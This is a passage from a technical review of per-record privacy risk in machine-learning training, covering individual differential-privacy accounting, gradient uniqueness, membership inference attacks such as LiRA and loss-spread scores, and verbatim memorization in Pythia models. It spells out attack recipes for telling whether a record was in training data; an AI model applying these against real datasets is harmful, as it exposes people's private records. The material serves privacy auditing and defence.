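On CIFAR-10, where the standard bound was ε = 7.8, individual values ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, with a median of 6.7. About 35% of the images reached the maximum. On MNIST, which is easier, the standard bound was 2.4 and the median was 0.43. Only about 3% of its images reached the maximum.

Images that the model still predicted badly at the end of training tended to have the highest totals. On every dataset, the correlation between an image's ε and the logarithm of its final loss was above 0.9. Average ε was also 44.2% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for cars, the class with the highest. For a model that guessed gender from photographs of faces, average ε was 35.1% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest. The groups that a model classifies least accurately may therefore also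 have the weakest privacy protection.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the totals reflect real risk by running a simple loss attack on models trained with and without DP-SGD. Without DP-SGD, the attack was right 79.7% of the time on cats and 61.4% on ships, the class with the lowest average ε. With DP-SGD, it was right close to 50% of the time for every class. The attack was too weak to show whether the differences in ε mattered for the private models.

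The spread also depends on the clipping threshold, C. In a smaller network, nearly 70% of images reached the maximum when C was a tenth of the median gradient length at the start of training, compared with about 2% when C was 1.5 times the median. A low threshold shortens almost every gradient to the same length, which makes the records look equally exposed. Comparisons between records are therefore meaningful only within one run.

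### Why the totals are themselves sensitive

A patient's total depends on that patient's record. If a hospital published it, a high value would suggest that the record was hard for the model to predict, perhaps because the illness is rare. The standard ε doesn't reveal this, because it depends only on the training settings.

The hospital could still show each patient their own total. Yu and colleagues prove that doing so does not increase anyone else's privacy loss. The calculation uses only the patient's record and the sequence of models, and the noise already protects other people's data in that sequence. This argument fails for methods that measure a record's privacy loss relative to its particular dataset, because the total then also depends on other people's records.

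The developer can also publish summaries with added noise. On CIFAR-10, releasing the average and several quantiles this way required an additional ε of 0.1 and introduced an average error of 0.91%.

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) point out in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* that deleting the records with the highest totals and training again often exposes new records. This is called the privacy onion effect. A record can look ordinary only because the data contains similar ones, so removing those can make it an outlier. Yu and colleagues suggest collecting more data from the exposed groups instead.

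### Gradient uniqueness

Without added noise, the privacy loss is infinite for any record with a non-zero gradient, so individual accounting can't be used to distinguish a routine note from a rare one. But an outsider usually doesn't know the other records in the batch, which can hide a record whose gradient resembles those of the others.

Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, build a score on this idea. They start from the mutual information between the final model and whether a given record was in the training data. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the record is equally likely at first to be in or out of the training data, one bit is enough to determine which.

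The program computes θ(t+1) from θ(t) and the batch's average gradient, so θ(t+1) can't contain more about the record than those two together. The chain rule for mutual information splits what they contain into two parts:

information in θ(t+1) ≤ information in θ(t) + information the average gradient adds, given θ(t)

The same inequality applies to θ(t), and so on back to θ(0), which contains no information about the data because the developer chose it before training. The information in the final model is therefore at most the sum of what each step added. This part of the argument needs no assumption about the shape of the loss.

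The next task is to measure one step. Abdelghafar and colleagues treat the training set and each batch as random selections from a larger population, which makes the average gradient random too. If it follows a bell curve, its uncertainty depends only on how widely gradients vary in each direction. Adding the record to the population widens this variation along the direction of its own gradient g. How much that matters depends on the score

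gᵀ S⁻¹ g

where S is the sum of g_k g_kᵀ over all the other records, plus λI. Each product g_k g_kᵀ is a matrix that describes the spread contributed by one gradient. The term λI adds a small constant λ to the spread in every direction, because otherwise S might have no inverse. A record has a high score if its gradient is long in a direction where the others have little spread. This is the record's gradient uniqueness at that step, and Abdelghafar and colleagues add up the scores over the run.

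### An example with three gradients

Suppose a model has two parameters and a batch contains three records with gradients (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). All three gradients have length 1, so individual accounting would add the same privacy loss to each record's total. Let λ = 0.1.

For one of the two identical records, the other two gradients have a spread of 1 in each direction. With λ added, S has 1.1 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so the score is 1/1.1 = 0.91. For the third record, the other two gradients have a spread of 2 in the first direction and 0 in the second, so the diagonal entries of S are 2.1 and 0.1. The third record's gradient lies entirely in the second direction, so its score is 1/0.1 = 10.

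| λ | Score of each identical record | Score of the third record | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 101 |

The third record's score is 1/λ, which grows without limit as λ shrinks. This is appropriate because, without noise, any movement of the second parameter proves that the record was in the batch. When λ is very large, differences in direction have little effect, and the score becomes about ‖g‖²/λ. Like the privacy loss under DP-SGD, this is a squared length divided by a constant, with λ acting as the variance of the added noise.

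Low scores for near-copies can be misleading, though. If the two identical gradients came from two notes about the same patient, each note would lower the other's score without making the patient any safer. To measure the risk to patients, a developer would have to score all of each patient's notes together.

### A matrix the size of the batch

Calculated directly, the score is hopelessly expensive. S has a row and a column for every parameter, which for the 124 million parameters of the smallest GPT-2 means about 15 million billion entries. Abdelghafar and colleagues avoid this by limiting the comparison to the current batch and rearranging the algebra. The rearrangement needs only a matrix K that contains the inner product of every pair of gradients in the batch. (An inner product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.) For each record they compute

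h = the record's diagonal entry in K(K + λI)⁻¹

and the score is exactly h/(1 − h). In the example, h is 0.476 for each identical record and 0.909 for the third, which gives 0.91 and 10 again. With a batch of 16, K has 256 entries, however large the model is.

The program can compute the inner product of two gradients without storing the separate gradients, using the inputs and error signals that ordinary training already computes. In a linear layer, a gradient is the error signal times the input, so the inner product of two gradients is the product of their error signals times the inner product of their inputs. The two notes in the earlier word-count example had counts (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) and error signals 0.4 and −0.6. The product of the error signals is −0.24 and the inner product of the counts is 2. Multiplying these gives −0.48, the same as the inner product of the gradients (0.8,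 0, 0.4) and (−0.6, −0.6, 0).

On a small network, this method took 0.04 seconds, compared with 5.47 for the direct method, and their scores differed by at most about two ten-billionths. On GPT-2, it added about 12% to the time per step. That test used batches of only 16 texts, and the computation needed to solve for the scores grows with the cube of the batch size. For a batch of about 518,000 sequences, like VaultGemma's, K would have about 270 billion entries, so a monitor would have to compare records within smaller groups.

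### Does the score find the texts that leak?

Abdelghafar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 400 sentences. Half stated well-known facts, such as the temperature at which water freezes. The rest were absurd, including one about a polka-dotted squirrel that lives on moonlight. The absurd sentences tended to score higher.

They compared gradient uniqueness with counterfactual memorization, a common measure of how much a model depends on one record. To calculate it, a researcher trains many models on different subsets of the data and measures how much better, on average, the models that trained on the record perform on it than the models that did not. A sentence about Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo gets a low value, because models can complete it without having seen it. One of many copies of a text also gets a low value, because models can still learn the text from the other copies. The measure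 is an average over many training runs, but a developer releases the model from only one. In the test, it separated the facts from the absurdities less clearly than gradient uniqueness did.

The researchers then gave the model the first 12 tokens of selected sentences and counted how many it completed exactly.

| How they chose the sentences | Extracted of the top 20 | Of the top 40 | Of the top 80 |
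|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gradient uniqueness | 20 | 35 | 64 |
| Highest counterfactual memorization | 7 | 19 | 41 |
| At random (two trials of 20) | 5 and 9 | – | – |

The model completed all 20 of the sentences with the highest gradient uniqueness. All 20 were absurd sentences, which were easier to extract in general, but that doesn't fully explain the result. The two random trials, if typical, contained about 20 absurd sentences in total, and the model completed 11 of them. This suggests that, even among absurd sentences, the score ranked the more extractable ones higher.

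The test didn't include a cheaper rival such as the length of the gradient, so it can't show that comparing directions was worth the trouble. Dorseuil and colleagues provide better evidence for that. In linear regression with n records and p features, they prove that leaving a record out raises its loss by about

2 · error² · leverage / (n − p)

Here the error is how far the record lies from the true relationship, and leverage measures how unusual its features are. With n − p = 1,000, a record with an error of 2 and a leverage of 5 would have a gap of 0.04. If the error were 0.2, the gap would fall to 0.0004. An unusual patient whom the model predicts well is therefore hard to detect.

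Gradient uniqueness combines the same quantities, because a gradient in linear regression is the error times the input. Dorseuil and colleagues apply their formula to the last layer of trained networks. The resulting score identified the most vulnerable records better than either loss or gradient length. Gradient length is a weak guide in ordinary training. The score uses only the finished model, so it doesn't track how risk accumulates during training.

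Abdelghafar and colleagues also tested accumulated scores, using a GPT-2 model trained on news articles for 100 passes. They scored a few hundred articles at 11 checkpoints and added up each article's scores. Among 20 randomly chosen articles, two had totals that climbed steeply throughout, while others stayed low. The researchers then prompted the final model with the first 45 tokens of each article and counted the attack as successful if at least 98% of the continuation matched.

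Extraction generally became more successful as the total score rose, except in the highest-scoring group, where the attack succeeded on 70% of articles, compared with nearly 90% in the next-highest group. Abdelghafar and colleagues say that the model may contain information that a weak attack can't use. That is possible, but the same explanation could apply to any score that failed to predict extraction. Another possible explanation is that the model hasn't learned to predict articles that still have large gradients late in training, and so can't reproduce them word for word.

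### Why the score is an estimate and not a bound

The chain rule gives an upper bound on disclosure, but the steps that turn that bound into the gradient uniqueness score do not preserve the guarantee. Abdelghafar and colleagues nevertheless present the score as an upper bound.

One reason is the bell-curve assumption, which can make the result for one step too low. The formula takes the uncertainty when the record's membership in the data is unknown and subtracts the average uncertainty when it is known. For a given spread, a bell curve has the most uncertainty of any distribution, so using the bell-curve value for the first figure can only raise the result, which is safe. But using bell-curve values for the figures being subtracted can lower the result below the true value. The paper uses "approximately equal" at this point. The calculation also treats every record's membership as undecided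 at each step, although θ(t) already contains evidence about it.

The constant λ is also a problem because it has the same effect as adding noise to the gradients, and real training adds none. A network usually has far more parameters than a batch has records, so each gradient normally has some part that no combination of the others can produce. When λ is small, the score is roughly the squared length of that part divided by λ. Halving λ then nearly doubles every score without changing the model. The number of bits therefore depends on the choice of λ, although the ranking of records can stay the same.

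The formula for one step shows how little the absolute numbers mean. If half the population is in the training set and batches are relatively small, a score of s gives a limit of

½ log₂(1 + s) − ¼ log₂(1 + 2s) bits

A score of 10 gives 0.63 bits and a score of 100 gives 1.42 bits, although membership is at most one bit of information. In the news test, even the lowest average score among the 20 articles was 543.

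Using the batch as a stand-in for the population inflates the scores further, because it leaves out most of the records that might resemble the target. It also makes each record's score depend on which other records happen to be in its batch. In the three-record example, if one of the identical records had been in a different batch, the one that remained would have scored 10 instead of 0.91.

Finally, each step can only increase the total. If the model used a record in its first pass and later training erased all trace of it, the record's total would not fall. The running total resembles composition in this respect, and it better suits an observer who might have kept the early checkpoints than one who sees only the final model.

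A developer can still use the scores to decide which records to test first, but a low score doesn't show that a record is safe.

### Privacy from the randomness of the data

In *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci try to base a privacy guarantee on the same kind of uncertainty. Differential privacy protects a record even from someone who knows or chose all the others. Leemann and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who knows what typical records look like but not which ones the developer used, and who can't insert any. They argue that this assumption fits hospitals and banks, where outsiders can't add records. It doesn't fit federated learning with untrusted participants.

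The other records in the batch act as noise against such an attacker. Leemann and colleagues derive the best attack on a single average gradient, assuming large batches. They express its success as a shift μ in standard deviations, as Gaussian differential privacy does. The shift depends on gᵀ Σ⁻¹ g, where Σ describes how gradients vary across the population. This expression is almost the same as gradient uniqueness, but it needs no λ if gradients vary in every direction.

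For a record with a typically unusual gradient, the shift from one step is about

μ ≈ √(number of trained parameters / batch size)

With 650 parameters and batches of 650, μ is about 1, and the attacker can find about 9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Leemann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had 650 trained parameters because they trained only the last layer of an existing network. The whole training run met a target of μ = 0.86 without any added noise. To get μ = 1 for even one step of GPT-2, a developer would need a batch of about 124 million texts. The guarantee also averages over the records that might be drawn from the population and needs an upper limit on how unusual a gradient can be, so it is weakest for the rare cases that most need protection.

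Leemann and colleagues also tested how leakage adds up over five steps. Their attack improved slightly on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on two other datasets, whereas independent evidence from each step should have raised μ from 1.14 after one step to 2.54 after five. They explain that the parameters change so little between neighbouring steps that a second update mostly repeats the first. DP-SGD draws fresh noise at every step, so each update does provide a new measurement of the record. Without that noise, a total that counts every step as new evidence may rise faster than an attacker's knowledge.

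## How exposure to membership inference develops during training

Researchers can measure how much an attacker could learn at different points in training by saving checkpoints and running the same membership attack on each one. A running total of what each update could reveal doesn't measure this. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) tested a model every 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and found that every attack became steadily more accurate. But average accuracy can hide a few badly exposed records. Tracking individual records requires an attack that accounts for the differences between them.

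### Shadow models

Shadow models help distinguish members from easy non-members, whose loss can be just as low. An attacker or auditor trains these models the same way as the target model, some with a given record and some without it. Comparing them shows how much training on that record usually changes a model's response to it.

The strongest widely used attack of this kind is the one by Carlini and colleagues, known as the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA. It has four steps:

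1. Train many models, each on a random half of the available records, so that about half the models have trained on any given record.
2. For one record, compute each model's score ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. Compute the record's score on the target model and divide the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve. Answer "member" if the ratio passes a threshold.

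Suppose an unusual image scores about 4 on models that trained on it and about 1 on models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 for each group. If the target model gives it 3.5, that score is about 20 times as likely if the image was in the training data. An easy image might score about 6 with training and 5.8 without, with the same standard deviation. If the target model gives it 6, that score is only 1.02 times as likely if the image was in the training data. The model is more confident about the easy image, but the attacker learns almost nothing about whether the model trained on it.

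### A record as a moving point

Chen and colleagues use this attack to measure how exposed each record is during training. They save checkpoints of 20 shadow models every 10 epochs, up to epoch 400, and calculate a true and a false positive rate for every record at each checkpoint. The true positive rate for a given record is now the share of models trained on it for which the attack classifies it as a member, and the false positive rate is the same share among the models not trained on it.

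The two rates can be plotted as a point for each record, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. On the diagonal, where the rates are equal, the attack is only guessing, and records near the top left corner are the most exposed. For example, at epoch 50 the attack might classify a record as a member for three of the ten models that trained on it and two of the ten that did not. The record's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is then 0.1. If the counts are nine and one by epoch 200, the advantage has grown to 0.8 and the point has moved most of the way to the top left corner.

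The researchers trained the same type of network on four image datasets of increasing difficulty. The table shows how far the average point travelled on each dataset, relative to MNIST. An older, weaker attack gave nearly the same ratios.

| Dataset | Distance measured with LiRA | Distance measured with the older attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.8 | 3.7 |
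| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| CINIC-10 (more varied photographs) | 10.5 | 10.8 |

Only the ratios between the published distances are usable, because some of the distances are too large to be possible. Those for LiRA run from 12.8 to 135, but the square's sides have length 1, so even a point that crossed from corner to corner between each checkpoint and the next would travel only about 57 in total.

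Some records moved suddenly across the square of true and false positive rates. Chen and colleagues divide this square into nine equal cells and count the records that jump from the cell where both rates are below a third to the cell where the true positive rate is above two thirds and the false positive rate is still below a third. On CIFAR-10, the share of records making this jump between checkpoints peaked at about 13%. Averaging over all records would make these jumps look like a gradual rise.

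The cells are coarse, though. A record with a false positive rate of 30% still counts as highly vulnerable, although an attacker who wants a reliable list of members would need a rate hundreds of times lower. With 20 models, each rate depends on only about ten, so four changed answers can be enough for a jump, and some of the jumps may be noise.

Larger networks were more exposed to membership inference. On CIFAR-10, the average point moved 3.2 times as far for the largest of three networks as for the smallest, and the peak share of jumps was 13.9% for the largest, compared with about 10% for the other two. Chen and colleagues attribute this to depth and complexity, but most of the difference in distance appeared between two networks of the same depth. Doubling only the number of filters per layer, from 32 to 64, multiplied the distance by 3.1.

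### How early the exposed records stand out

To find out how early vulnerable records can be identified, Chen and colleagues add up the size of every change in each record's advantage up to any given checkpoint, then flag the records with the largest sums. By epoch 150, this had identified over 70% of the records that were vulnerable at the end of training. They conclude that a record's vulnerability is effectively settled early, and that developers have a "critical window" in which to act.

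If the vulnerable records had appeared at a constant rate, about 38% would have done so by epoch 150, more than a third of the way through the run. Exposure is therefore concentrated in the earlier part of training but not confined to its beginning. Chen and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, meaning the share of safe records that the method also flagged. Without it, the 70% means little, because flagging every record would find 100% of the vulnerable ones.

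A developer also can't get these paths from a single run. Each point averages over models with different starting parameters and different training data, so the path describes a training recipe. For one model, the attack gives a single result per record, so Dorseuil and colleagues argue that a record's vulnerability is not well defined for one model alone. A developer could use the method before the real run, but would have to train 20 more models.

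Averaging can also hide the circumstances of a particular run, such as when the model last saw a record. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers split the training data into ten parts and presented them in the same order in every epoch. With a constant learning rate, later parts were more vulnerable. With a learning rate that rose and then fell towards zero, vulnerability kept rising for a while after the learning rate peaked, then dropped sharply for the last parts, because the updates had become too small for the model to memorize much. The pattern remained when the researchers changed the order of the parts, so it came from the timing, not the records themselves.

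### Which records become exposed

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the records that moved furthest were those that were hard for the model to learn. The best predictor of how quickly a record became exposed was epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from having too few similar training examples rather than from noise in the data. The correlation reached 0.916 in the largest network. How late the model learned a record and how much that record influenced the model's predictions correlated less strongly with exposure, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

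Among records with no positive advantage, the correlation with difficulty was negative. Chen and colleagues suggest that hard records in this group help the model learn general patterns, which lowers the records' risk. A simpler explanation is that the attack's results vary more for hard records. Their measured advantages would then scatter further from zero in both directions, and selecting only those below zero would produce a negative correlation.

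The length of a record's gradient had almost no correlation with exposure, between about −0.01 and 0.01. This is surprising at first because under DP-SGD a record's privacy loss at each step depends directly on this length. The reason may be that once a network has memorized an unusual image, its loss on that image is low and the gradient is short, as for an easy image. Gradient length then no longer distinguishes the two, although the unusual image had long gradients earlier.

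Gradient length was more useful in other experiments, but unreliable. Dorseuil and colleagues measured how many of the most vulnerable 1% of records were among the 5% with the longest gradients in a finished model. Picking 5% of records at random would find 5% of the vulnerable ones. Picking by gradient length found 36.8% on CIFAR-10 and 82.3% on images of blood cells, but only 5.3% for a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Gradient uniqueness is meant to improve on gradient length by also comparing the gradients' directions.

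### A dispute about flatter solutions

Developers can also change how the optimizer turns gradients into updates. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first finds the small change to the parameters that would raise the loss most, then updates the model to reduce the loss at that nearby point. This steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. Models from these regions often do better on new data, so one might expect them to memorize less.

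Chen and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, the share of records jumping into the high-risk cell peaked at 2.7% with standard gradient descent and 0.9% with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At the end of training, the records in the SAM models lay close to the diagonal.

Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*. They trained models on 256 random halves of each dataset and attacked them with LiRA. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 12.5% with SAM and 8.8% with standard gradient descent, even though the SAM models were more accurate on new images. LiRA also detected more members with SAM on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes, and on sets of shopping and hospital records.

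Kim and colleagues explain this through the attacker's false alarms, which tend to occur when the model is extremely confident about a record it never trained on. They prove that, in a linear model that fits its training data exactly, a SAM-like method makes the outputs for unseen records vary less, under certain assumptions about the data. The outputs for members stay the same, so the attacker makes fewer false alarms without missing more members. They also found that SAM models memorize more of the unusual but valid examples, such as tigers in water. This helps the models recognize similar images later, but it makes those training examples easier to identify.

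Kim and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they used many more models and found the same effect across several datasets and attacks. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on one dataset and stopped at epoch 160. Their result for standard gradient descent is also hard to reconcile with their main experiment, where the same network on the same dataset had a peak of 13.9% with AdamW, another common optimizer that they describe as having a similar effect. A developer shouldn't rely on SAM to protect privacy.

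### The spread of a record's loss

Shadow models multiply the compute needed for training, so researchers have looked for signals of privacy risk that an ordinary run already produces. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, save each record's loss once per epoch and use the interquartile range of the saved values as the signal. This range is the difference between the values one quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list.

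An ordinary image's loss might fall to 0.1 in the first tenth of training and stay there, so both quartiles are 0.1 and the spread is 0. The loss on an image learned late might stay at 2 for the first 40% of training and then fall to 0.1, which gives a spread of 1.9. The loss on an image the model never learns might stay at 2 throughout, which also gives a spread of 0, because training has hardly changed how the model responds to that image.

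CIFAR-10 images with a high loss early in training were more exposed to membership inference if the model later learned them well. LiRA could identify 29% of these images, compared with 12% of the high-loss images the model learned only partly and 5% of average images.

To test the score, Pollock and colleagues trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs and attacked it using LiRA with 256 shadow models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 2,435 of the training images. These included 92% of the 250 images with the largest loss spread, compared with about 10% for images chosen at random and about 20% for images chosen by either final loss or gradient length. Choosing by loss spread gave 97% on CIFAR-100 and 79% for a smaller network on CIFAR-10.

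They also compared the score with attacks that use fewer shadow models. In this test, an image counted as vulnerable if any of three strong attacks could identify it.

| Method | Shadow models | Vulnerable images among the top 1% | Among the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 16 | 99% | 92% |
| RMIA, a newer attack that needs fewer models | 2 | 96% | 80% |
| Loss spread | 0 | 93% | 77% |
| Low final loss | 0 | 11% | 5% |

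The average loss over the whole run identified vulnerable images about as well as the spread did, so the exact formula matters little. But the drop in loss from one early epoch to the last was right only 51% of the time on CIFAR-10, so a useful measure seems to need most of the training history. Pollock and colleagues also cite earlier work that found a strong link between attack success and gradient length averaged over training.

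Saving the losses raised the time per epoch from 20.9 to 21.1 seconds, a difference within measurement error. Many image-training programs randomly crop or flip each image, and recomputing the loss on the original images raised the time to 24.8 seconds. By comparison, 256 shadow models require 256 more complete training runs. Computing Dorseuil and colleagues' score for finished models is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training 200 shadow models.

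The loss spread ranks records by risk, but Pollock and colleagues have no reliable way to choose the score above which a record is in danger. A developer could therefore find the most exposed records without learning whether any of them are seriously exposed. The top of the ranking also misses many vulnerable records. The 1,250 images with the largest spread included only 39% of the vulnerable ones, and reaching about 90% meant taking the top fifth of the training data.

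These figures come from completed runs, so they don't show how well the score would work as an early warning. Pollock and colleagues also looked at how the scores change during training, and found that most images had similar scores until about epoch 30. Between epochs 30 and 80, most scores fell, which made the minority of images with high scores easier to pick out. A developer who checked at epoch 20 might therefore see little difference between records that later become exposed and those that don't.

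### The slope of a record's confidence

In federated learning, each participant can watch the shared model change from round to round. Chang, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning*, give participants a cheap way to check how exposed their own records are. The participant notes c(u), the probability that the model gives to a record's correct label in round u, and fits a straight line to these values. The slope of the line is

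slope = Σ (u − ū) · c(u) / Σ (u − ū)²

where ū is the average round number. If a member's confidence goes from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 over four rounds, the slope is 0.2. An easy non-member might have a confidence of 0.9 in every round, giving a slope of 0. In the last round the two records look identical, but the slope separates them.

Unlike the loss spread, this method includes a way to set a threshold. The participant keeps some records out of training and sets the threshold at the slope that only, say, 0.5% of them exceed. In one test, 500 held-out records worked almost as well as 5,000. With 100, the attack was no better than guessing, because a single false alarm among 100 records is already a 1% rate.

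Chang and colleagues split the CIFAR datasets among four participants and attacked the model updates each one sent to the server. For comparison, they ran LiRA with 16 shadow models. They also combined shadow models with the slope.

| Attack | True positive rate at 1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Same, CIFAR-100 | Computing time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of confidence | 12.9% | 54.4% | 1.2 seconds |
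| LiRA, 16 shadow models | 8.3% | 15.2% | 76 seconds |
| Slope with 16 shadow models (best version) | 15.5% | 62.6% | 94 seconds |

LiRA was at a disadvantage here because it examined only one version of the model and had far fewer shadow models than the 256 that Pollock and colleagues used. A fairer test of the history's value keeps the shadow models and changes only the score. When Chang and colleagues ran LiRA on the slope, its true positive rate at a 0.5% false positive rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 6.9% to 41.5%. The slope without any shadow models reached 43.2%, so nearly all the improvement came from using the sequence of models.

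The high figures for CIFAR-100 also reflect severe overfitting. The models classified every training image correctly but only 34% of new ones. On an easy set of medical images, where the models were almost perfect on both training and new images, the slope worked no better than guessing. The 1.2 seconds is also about half as long as the 2.3 seconds a participant spent on training per round, although many participants already run most of these calculations when they monitor the model's accuracy.

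On CIFAR-10, the slope attack kept finding more members after the shared model's accuracy on both training and new images had stopped improving. The success of simpler attacks barely changed over the same period. Someone monitoring only accuracy or one of these simpler attacks would have missed the growing leakage.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Leakage can also rise quickly and then level off. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and developers often fine-tune them with many passes over a small set of demonstrations. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one such model, OpenVLA, on half of a dataset (216 demonstrations of simulated tasks) and kept the other half as non-members.

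The attacker has the image, the instruction and the robot's movement from a single moment of a demonstration. The attacker asks the model for a movement and measures how far it is from the recorded one. A small error suggests that the model trained on that moment. This attack needs no access to the model's probabilities or parameters.

Before fine-tuning, the attack's AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. It rose to 0.80 after 1,000 steps and 0.91 by 3,000, then stayed between 0.92 and 0.93 from 5,000 steps to the end of the run. The robot's success rate on its tasks also rose, from 60% at 1,000 steps to about 70% later.

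Stopping early would therefore be a poor defence. If a developer stopped at 1,000 steps, the model would lose about ten percentage points of task success, and the attack would still reach an AUC of 0.80. Stopping after 5,000 steps would make almost no difference to this attack. The plateau is for one attack on one checkpoint at a time, so later updates could still reveal something new to someone who has all of them.

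An attacker who has the images from a whole demonstration doesn't need to know the recorded movements. Peng and colleagues found that OpenVLA moved more smoothly when shown images from a demonstration it had trained on. On the same tasks, smoothness alone separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.999. The AUC was only 0.55 for another robot model, π0-fast, so this signal depends heavily on the model.

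### An early checkpoint as a reference

Saved checkpoints can also help a developer audit the finished model. LiRA needs shadow models to estimate how a model would score a record without having trained on it. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) estimates this from similar images that were not in the training data. These neighbours either come from a test set or are generated with an image model. If the target record scores much higher than its neighbours, it was probably a member.

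It is difficult to choose how similar the neighbours should be to the target. If they differ too much, their scores are a poor guide to how hard the target is. If they are too similar and the model has memorized the target, their scores rise as well, which hides the gap the auditor is looking for. Rita and colleagues therefore score the neighbours on an early checkpoint, when the model has learned general patterns but memorized few individual images, and score the target on the finished model.

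The experiments used 64 models per setting and 500 canaries, which are test records that an auditor plants in the training data. The canaries were mislabelled so that the models would memorize them. On CIFAR-100, with neighbours from the test set and no privacy protection, using the early checkpoint raised the true positive rate from 74.9% to 99.0% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, the best version reached 85.0%, compared with 23.4% for an earlier audit that also needs only one training run and 97.0% for LiRA.

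The gains were smaller for models trained with DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10, the best version demonstrated an ε of 1.78, compared with 1.29 for the earlier one-run audit and 2.99 for LiRA. Its true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate was 2.5%, compared with 12.2% for LiRA.

Some of the improvement may come from selecting the best results. Nobody knows in advance when memorization will begin, so Rita and colleagues save several checkpoints and use the one with the highest measured leakage. For the generated neighbours, they also report the best result from a range of settings. To get a valid lower bound, an auditor would have to choose the checkpoint and settings on one group of canaries and measure leakage on another.

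An outside attacker can use this method only if the developer has released early checkpoints or someone has leaked them. For the developer, the main drawbacks of keeping a few are the storage they take up and the risk of a leak.

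## How memorized text forms, fades and returns

An auditor who uses an early checkpoint as a reference has to guess when memorization begins, but with some language models researchers can observe it. The Pythia models, an older open family, come with their checkpoints, their training text and the order in which that text was used, so anyone can check which passages a model repeats word for word at each stage of the run.

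### The 32-token test

The usual test for verbatim memorization gives a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and lets it continue by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token each time. The passage counts as memorized if the model's next 32 tokens match the original exactly. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) ran this test on Pythia in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*. To save computation, they tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence, which left about 97% of the text unexamined.

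A passage can be mostly memorized before the test detects it, because one wrong token out of 32 is enough to fail. If the most probable token is correct 80% of the time, independently at each position, all 32 will be correct only about 0.08% of the time. At 98% per token, the chance rises to 52%.

A test result can also support less than it seems to. Three claims about a text need separate evidence:

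- Someone can extract the text from the model now.
- Training on the text changed the model.
- Someone could extract the text later, after further training.

The 32-token test shows only whether the text can be extracted now, using one prompt and one way of choosing tokens. A model can pass without having trained on that exact text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites several cases in which language models completed texts they had never seen word for word. This might happen with a software licence, for example, if the model trained on many slightly different versions. The text may also have left a trace in a model that fails the test, since any record with a non-zero gradient changes the parameters.

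### Memorization starts early

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced how Pythia models memorized particular passages. They compared four groups of 32 passages: two that could be extracted from the finished model and two control groups that could not. Following *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), they call a memorized passage "recited" if it occurs more than five times in the training data and "recollected" if it occurs five times or fewer. They excluded code and passages that follow a simple repeating pattern.

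In the one-billion-parameter model, the average loss on recited passages diverged from that on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected passages did so by step 1,000. Both points fall within the first 1% of the roughly 143,000 training steps. By step 10,000, the model's most probable token was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorized passages, nearly twice the share for the controls. Yet even halfway through training, only about half of the memorized passages passed the 32-token test.

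The model's performance on basic English grammar also reached its first plateau at around step 10,000. Memorization therefore began before the model had learned the general patterns of the language. An auditor looking for a Pythia checkpoint from before memorization would have to choose a very early one.

### A text's own pull and the pull of other data

To explain why some passages become memorized, Eichin and colleagues split each change in a passage's loss into contributions from different parts of the update. These include every sequence in the batch and weight decay, a routine step that shrinks all the parameters slightly. Each contribution is a product of three numbers:

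change in loss = − sensitivity × size of the update × alignment

Sensitivity is the length of the passage's gradient, averaged along the path from the old parameters to the new ones. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the part of the update under study, signed so that a positive value means the passage's loss falls. At an alignment of 1, that part of the update lowers the loss as much as its size allows. At 0 it leaves the loss unchanged, and at −1 it raises the loss as much as its size allows.

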